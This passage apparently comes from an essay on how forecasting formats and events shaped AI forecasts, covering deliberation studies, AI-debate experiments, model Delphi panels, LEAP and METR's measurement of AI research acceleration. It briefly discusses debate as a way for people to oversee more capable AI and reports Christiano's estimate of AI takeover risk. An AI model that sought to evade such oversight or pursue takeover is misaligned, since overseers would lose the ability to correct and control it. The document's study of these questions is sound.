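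Some evidence suggests that teams do better on real forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and the teams were more accurate. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites Tetlock's book about the project among several works showing that forecasters can benefit from structured interaction. It also cites Dezecache and colleagues (2022), who found that small groups predicted the future better than individuals and crowds.

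Most of the project's questions resolved within a year, so its teams could see which members' reasons had led to good forecasts and pay more attention to them. A team that forecasts the risk from AI by 2100 gets no such feedback, and may end up following the members who write best.

### Consensus, devil's advocates and rival plans

The experiments on estimates don't show whether a format brings out good objections. Researchers in business schools have studied this by asking groups to plan a company's strategy. Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, describes the three procedures they usually compare:

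- **Consensus.** Members exchange ideas freely, look for common ground and settle on a plan that everyone accepts.
- **Devil's advocacy.** Half the group proposes a plan, and the other half looks for faults in every part of it.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** Each half prepares a plan that opposes the other's, and then the two halves debate their assumptions and recommendations.

Suppose half of a group predicts that by 2035 a large company will run its accounts department without people. Under devil's advocacy, the other half would only need to find flaws in the argument. Under dialectical inquiry, it would have to build and defend its own forecast, for example one that assumes legislators won't change the law on signatures.

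Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry to business planning. In the 1960s he studied a company whose top executives had split into two camps, and he showed that every one of the company's operating figures could support either camp's plan. The executives disagreed about assumptions, though they had thought they were arguing about the data. Kokotajlo and Narayanan were in a similar position, since both expected the economy of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

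In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus. Judges preferred the plans from the groups that had to argue, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, then tested middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Again the arguing groups made better decisions, with no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Members of the arguing groups said they had rethought their assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept the group's decision. With practice, all the groups improved and took less time.

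*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) tested whether the groups did better than their members would have done alone. The consensus groups' plans were not significantly better than those of their average member. Both kinds of group that argued made better recommendations than even their best member.

This seems to conflict with the auditorium experiment, where groups that had to agree did much better than their members. The kind of question may explain the difference. A person who knows something relevant to a question of fact can often convince the rest quickly, but nobody can prove the others wrong about a business strategy, so a group that wants to agree may settle for what its average member already thought. If so, consensus is a poor choice for AI forecasts, which are closer to business strategy in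 this respect.

Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computer business game in place of written cases. Their participants enjoyed arguing more than reaching consensus, the opposite of the earlier finding. Groups that used dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking. But each procedure was tested with only four student groups and two groups of managers, and a company can spend too much on research. They proposed a variation in which each half of a group argues for the other half's plan. Opponents in the 2023 study summarized each other's views, which served a similar purpose.

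Results also depend on what a method is compared with. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the traditional "expert approach", in which managers base decisions on staff experts' analyses and proposals. Charles Schwenk used this approach as the baseline for a 1990 meta-analysis and found clearer evidence for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. A method that beats an expert's report may still be no better than ordinary discussion.

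These experiments are closer to AI forecasting than the almanac questions are, because strategy also depends on assumptions that nobody can check in time. But the 1986 study measured the quality of plans by judges' ratings. Judges may like a plan that deals with many objections, while a forecast that does so can still be wrong.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate has usually agreed to object, whether or not they believe the objection. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether such objections work as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains a first-person account of two of the experiments.

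In the experiment that Nemeth began in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They chose among eight bands, from $75,000 or less to more than $525,000, and everyone chose a low one, as the researchers expected from earlier tests. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written in advance by the researchers. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

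Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by giving people a management problem and counting the solutions they suggested. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the position they argued, and one known to agree with it. None of the three improved the number or quality of solutions, but sincere dissent improved both. Asking someone to argue a position removed the benefit of dissent even when the group knew they believed it.

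The "sincere" dissenter was working for the researchers and typing from a script, so the experiment measured only how listeners respond to someone they believe to be sincere. It did not test the benefit of real dissenters' better knowledge of the evidence, which is probably the larger advantage for AI forecasts. Narayanan's objections about slow adoption came from years of work on how organisations use software, and a volunteer would have struggled to match them.

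Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some unanimous from the start and some divided, and told some of the groups to use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to reduce people's tendency to look for information that supports their favourite option.

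Nemeth's results seem to conflict with the business-school studies, in which devil's advocates did help. One possible reason is that the business-school advocates made up half of a group and had to work through a whole plan, whereas Nemeth's was one person sending a few scripted messages. The studies also measured different outcomes, and none measured forecast accuracy. If they apply to AI forecasting at all, they suggest that an organiser should look for a sincere critic first and assign the role only if nobody disagrees. For example, a team at an AI company whose members all expect AGI by 2030 would do better to invite a sceptical economist than to ask a colleague to play devil's advocate.

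### One advocate or two

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared something close to a one-sided essay with something close to a two-sided debate, using AI systems as the speakers. They were interested in debate as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do.

The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). Judges chose between a true statement and a false one and said how confident they were. Some then read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI that defended one statement, which might be the false one. Then the judges chose again.

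After a debate, the share of human judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the judges who read debates started below chance and didn't finish far above it. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debates seem to have corrected some false beliefs, but many judges were still wrong afterwards.

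The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Groups of judges did best with a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The debaters were assigned their sides, so the result suggests that assigned speakers can help an audience choose between two answers, even if they don't make people think more widely. But one side was always defending a false answer, and the other could point to facts that showed it was false. Neither side has such facts in a debate about whether AI will replace most workers by 2040. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. AI company employees who debate outsiders also know things that their audience doesn't, but they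 may not be free to disclose them.

### Language models that read each other's reasons

Schneider and Schramm gave groups of three language models 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model made a forecast and wrote down its reasons. It then read all three models' forecasts and reasons and made a second forecast. The group's answer was the median of the second forecasts. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others contained three copies of one model. In some groups every model received all the background information, and in others each received a different third.

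The researchers scored the groups with log loss, the log score with its sign reversed. The table shows each average score as a probability. A group that gave this probability to the true outcome of every question would have earned the same score.

| Models in the group | Information | Before reading the others' reasons | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different | Same for all | 60.6% | 61.8% |
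| Three different | A different third each | 62.2% | 63.6% |
| Three copies | Same for all | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| Three copies | A different third each | 59.6% | 59.2% |

The different models improved by about one point, and the copies got slightly worse. Only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant. The researchers ran four such tests, and if none of the effects were real, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one looking this strong. The improvement in the second row was just as big, but it varied so much between questions that confirming it would take roughly 450 questions.

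The background information didn't significantly improve even the models' first forecasts, so they had little worth pooling. Schneider and Schramm had expected discussion to help mainly by letting the models pool their information. They speculate that copies of one model share the same errors and learn nothing new from reading their own reasoning back. If so, organisers should choose panel members with different sources and training.

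In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi panels made up entirely of AI models. In each panel, five copies of one model played different experts, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and another copy summarised their answers between rounds. Panels of the leading models predicted an AI system's score on a cybersecurity test from other systems' scores, with errors of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. Averaging the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This result is little evidence about the Delphi method, however, because the panels answered these questions in a single round without feedback.

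The multi-round panels of models were meant to reproduce three studies with human experts. In SaferAI's early trial on malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one of them. The models' probabilities were also close to those of SaferAI's ransomware experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were not. The third study was about how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, the models' medians were about half that of the human experts, and for 2300 the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

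All these human and AI panels were most uncertain about distant dates and open-ended quantities, which are also what forecasters of AI progress most want to know. A model's agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because models learn from texts that experts wrote.

Giving the models different expert personas produced little disagreement. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave forecasts that differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after the summary. The same persona on two different models gave forecasts that differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. An organiser who wants a range of views from AI should therefore use several models and compare their forecasts before the discussion begins.

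### What researchers can randomise

Experts are scarce, and comparing formats takes many of them. Suppose one format moves people's estimates 5 points more than another on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 16 × (10/5)², or 64, people per format. Comparing four formats would take 256 experts, nearly as many as Saeri and colleagues recruited for their Delphi study of AI risks. It would take more if members of a group influence each other, as they should. The same experts also can't simply be reused across formats, because someone who has heard an argument in a debate would bring it to a later Delphi panel.

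Because a model can start afresh each time, researchers can give it the same question in every format, hundreds of times, without dropouts. They can also show one panel only the numbers and another the reasons, remove a piece of evidence, or change a word. Lorenz and Fritz reworded a question after their model panels gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five panelists had started from about $165,000, which is the average across all victims. After the rewording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. With people, finding and fixing this misunderstanding would have meant reconvening the panel.

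After newer ice-sheet measurements were added to the sea-level briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel lowered its medians by 11% to 28%. Changing the evidence in a briefing on AGI could similarly show which piece of evidence a forecast depends on. But the result would describe the model's forecast, and the model has probably been trained on the best-known essays on both sides. Its developer may also have a stake in the result.

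A format may also affect models and people differently. Carro and colleagues tested debate with both human and AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, and in most settings the weaker models gained far less than people did. When several copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a correct minority gave way more often than an incorrect one, even when the correct minority was more confident. In panels of different models, the incorrect minority gave way more often. An organiser could use models to find confusing questions and to choose two promising versions of a procedure, and then randomly assign real experts to those two. By the same rule of thumb, that would take 128 people.

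## What changed AI forecasts between 2023 and 2026

In November 2026, Eli Lifland moved his median date for AI that can take over AI research forward by about three years, within days of reading one report. In 2022, superforecasters in the persuasion tournament changed their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by about a tenth of a percentage point after four months of discussion. A date and a small probability aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that forecasters respond much more to events than to arguments. If so, a dialogue or debate format could draw out excellent objections and still change few forecasts.

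### A panel without debate

LEAP is a monthly survey of AI experts that also includes superforecasters and a sample of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it will run for three years. Participants don't have to debate or reply to one another, but they can read what the others thought because the institute publishes the results of each round.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

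On LEAP, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any debate. In the tournament, their gap on extinction also roughly halved, and the organisers couldn't tell how much of that came from the discussion. The LEAP result is some reason to doubt that much of it did, although the experts moved in the tournament, while on LEAP it was mainly the superforecasters.

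Most individuals changed little, with about 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer, though this is a loose test because one level separates credit cards from electricity. After the same nine months of news, 15% became much more impressed with AI, rising by more than a level, and 11% became much less impressed, falling by more than a level.

LEAP's short-range forecasts have mostly been too low. Late in 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three,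 though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still too low, but such a small test makes the progress look more sudden than it was.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with events, using LEAP's questions, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, public remarks by company leaders, and his own predictions. He compared each predicted figure with the outcome and, for his formal forecasts, checked whether the outcome fell inside the range he gave.

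| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of LEAP) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
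| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He blamed two mistakes for his forecasting progress that was too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when on a steady trend it can take as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Later events corrected the first mistake, but somebody could have pointed out the second in a conversation, because it was an error of reasoning.

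Todd's choice of forecasts could favour his conclusion. He sits on LEAP and had published a case for AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the idea that sceptics were wrong. Most of the big misses are in mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, so they may amount to one large error. He acknowledges that most forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment so far.

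He also judged the groups by different standards. He found that company leaders' claims about the next six months were quite accurate if given six to 18 months to come true. But a six-month forecast that takes 18 months to come true is off by a factor of three, which is more than "slightly" too optimistic. Company leaders also choose what to predict, whereas LEAP's members answer the questions they are given.

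Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a milder result from a survey about the end of 2025. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a test of AI research engineering, but they expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and AI reached 82%. Cotra answered the same survey and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

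These forecasters were predicting over a shorter period, and many had better information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 participants answered after that announcement. Todd therefore has good evidence that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress for the period and questions he chose, but weaker evidence about who forecasts AI well in general.

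### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has described its changes of mind in unusual detail. Its members have some record of accurate short-range forecasts. Among the staff who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th in the 2025 survey, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the AI 2027 scenario appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

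The bigger change came in December. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"), reported the new dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributed the delay to physical limits, such as shortages of electricity and chips. The group itself attributed much of the delay to its new expectation that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before coding was fully automated.

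In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the two had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which nobody had measured directly.

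By August the group had moved its dates slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added that better models and evidence had left its members "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later they changed their forecasts again, this time by years.

### What METR measured

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It measured progress with an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

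METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't increased its training compute any faster than before. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but warned that this figure was very uncertain. Staff who answered informal polls reported working about 12 times faster with the best internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because faster employees don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

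METR acknowledged that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR found no serious obstacle to another year of rapid progress, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team.

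Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. As thezvi explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to defend.

### A forecast the model had called unlikely

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Roughly, the index rose 90% faster than before, and 80% of that increase is 72%, which gives the factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo had thought a speed-up that large very unlikely, even though his version of the group's model was the most aggressive.

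They then used several methods to estimate when AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers. Extending recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also went back to the August model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date in these was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, because the speed-up in the remaining simulations had grown less abruptly than in many of the others.

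This last method's early date comes from unlikely runs of a model that the team agrees went wrong. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had reached such a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure and reached no strong conclusion. The simple trends don't depend on that model and also point mostly to 2027, but several rely on Anthropic's figures or on staff reports of their own productivity. If METR's 80% is too high, most of these methods will give dates that are too early.

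### Christiano and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano gave new estimates in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies proceeded at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

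He had expected the Olympiad gold of 2025 to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only to 40%, so other things must have since moved him to these figures. He told Patel that the situation had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and thezvi described his predictions as a reaction to METR's findings, but it isn't clear from the interview how much of the change came from them.

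The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts after the METR report, because he had already made the major ones. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work, and he asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm it. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than Lifland's group did, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

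Mowshowitz's forecast ended up fairly close to that of Lifland's group, but they used different evidence. Mowshowitz trusted the companies' own accounts, while the group gave more weight to METR's measurements. A record of what changed each forecaster's mind would list the METR report for the group and ordinary public statements, months earlier, for Mowshowitz.

In a conversation with Patel later that month, Ege Erdil still gave only a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that no AI breakthrough should make anyone doubt their view, so they presumably would not change their forecast much because of METR's result.

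### Deciding what counts as evidence

There is a fairly strong case that forecasters change their estimates because of events rather than discussion. LEAP's members changed their answers without a debate. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, several of the people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policy news. Lifland's group credited the METR report most and did not credit any opponent's argument.

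But METR's number mattered to the AI Futures Project because its members had argued for years that AI's effect on research speed would determine when superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks that laws, institutions and real-world data set the pace can accept the same number and still forecast several decades. The group's August model already showed what a speed-up of 1.7 times would mean, before anyone knew that METR would report one.

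People can also learn from an argument which measurement to wait for. Some months before the report, Todd considered the same possible acceleration in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. He noted that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training computing power might explain it. METR's finding that training computing power was not the cause would have been a technical detail if Todd had not raised that possibility.

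Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, described in May how such disagreements can end. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she compared science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they would help a careful person guess the truth. Science is similarly strict about what it admits, which makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. But science can produce facts strong enough to persuade people who started with very different beliefs.

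Suppose Anna gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion by 2030, and Ben gives it 1%. They read a report that is twice as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, Anna should move to 67% and Ben to 2%, so they still disagree. If the report were a thousand times as likely instead, Anna should move to 99.9% and Ben to 91%.

By Cotra's standard, the public version of METR's report is closer to testimony than to an experiment, because outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It can still give someone who trusts METR a good reason to change a forecast, but a person who doesn't, or who doubts that Anthropic's benchmarks measure research ability, may reasonably give it little weight. Whether Ben treats the report as strong or weak evidence depends on arguments about points like METR's trustworthiness and what the benchmarks measure.

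Cotra thought the usual scientific standards might be too slow for AI. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study newer tools, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. She still hoped for a scientific consensus in time, and expected it to come from a mix of experiments, arguments about how to interpret them, and seeing whose predictions came true.

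Forecasters can do some of that arguing before the results arrive. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, given several hypothetical findings. Once such answers are written down, a forecaster who later ignores the finding, or changes her forecast far more than she said she would, has to explain why.
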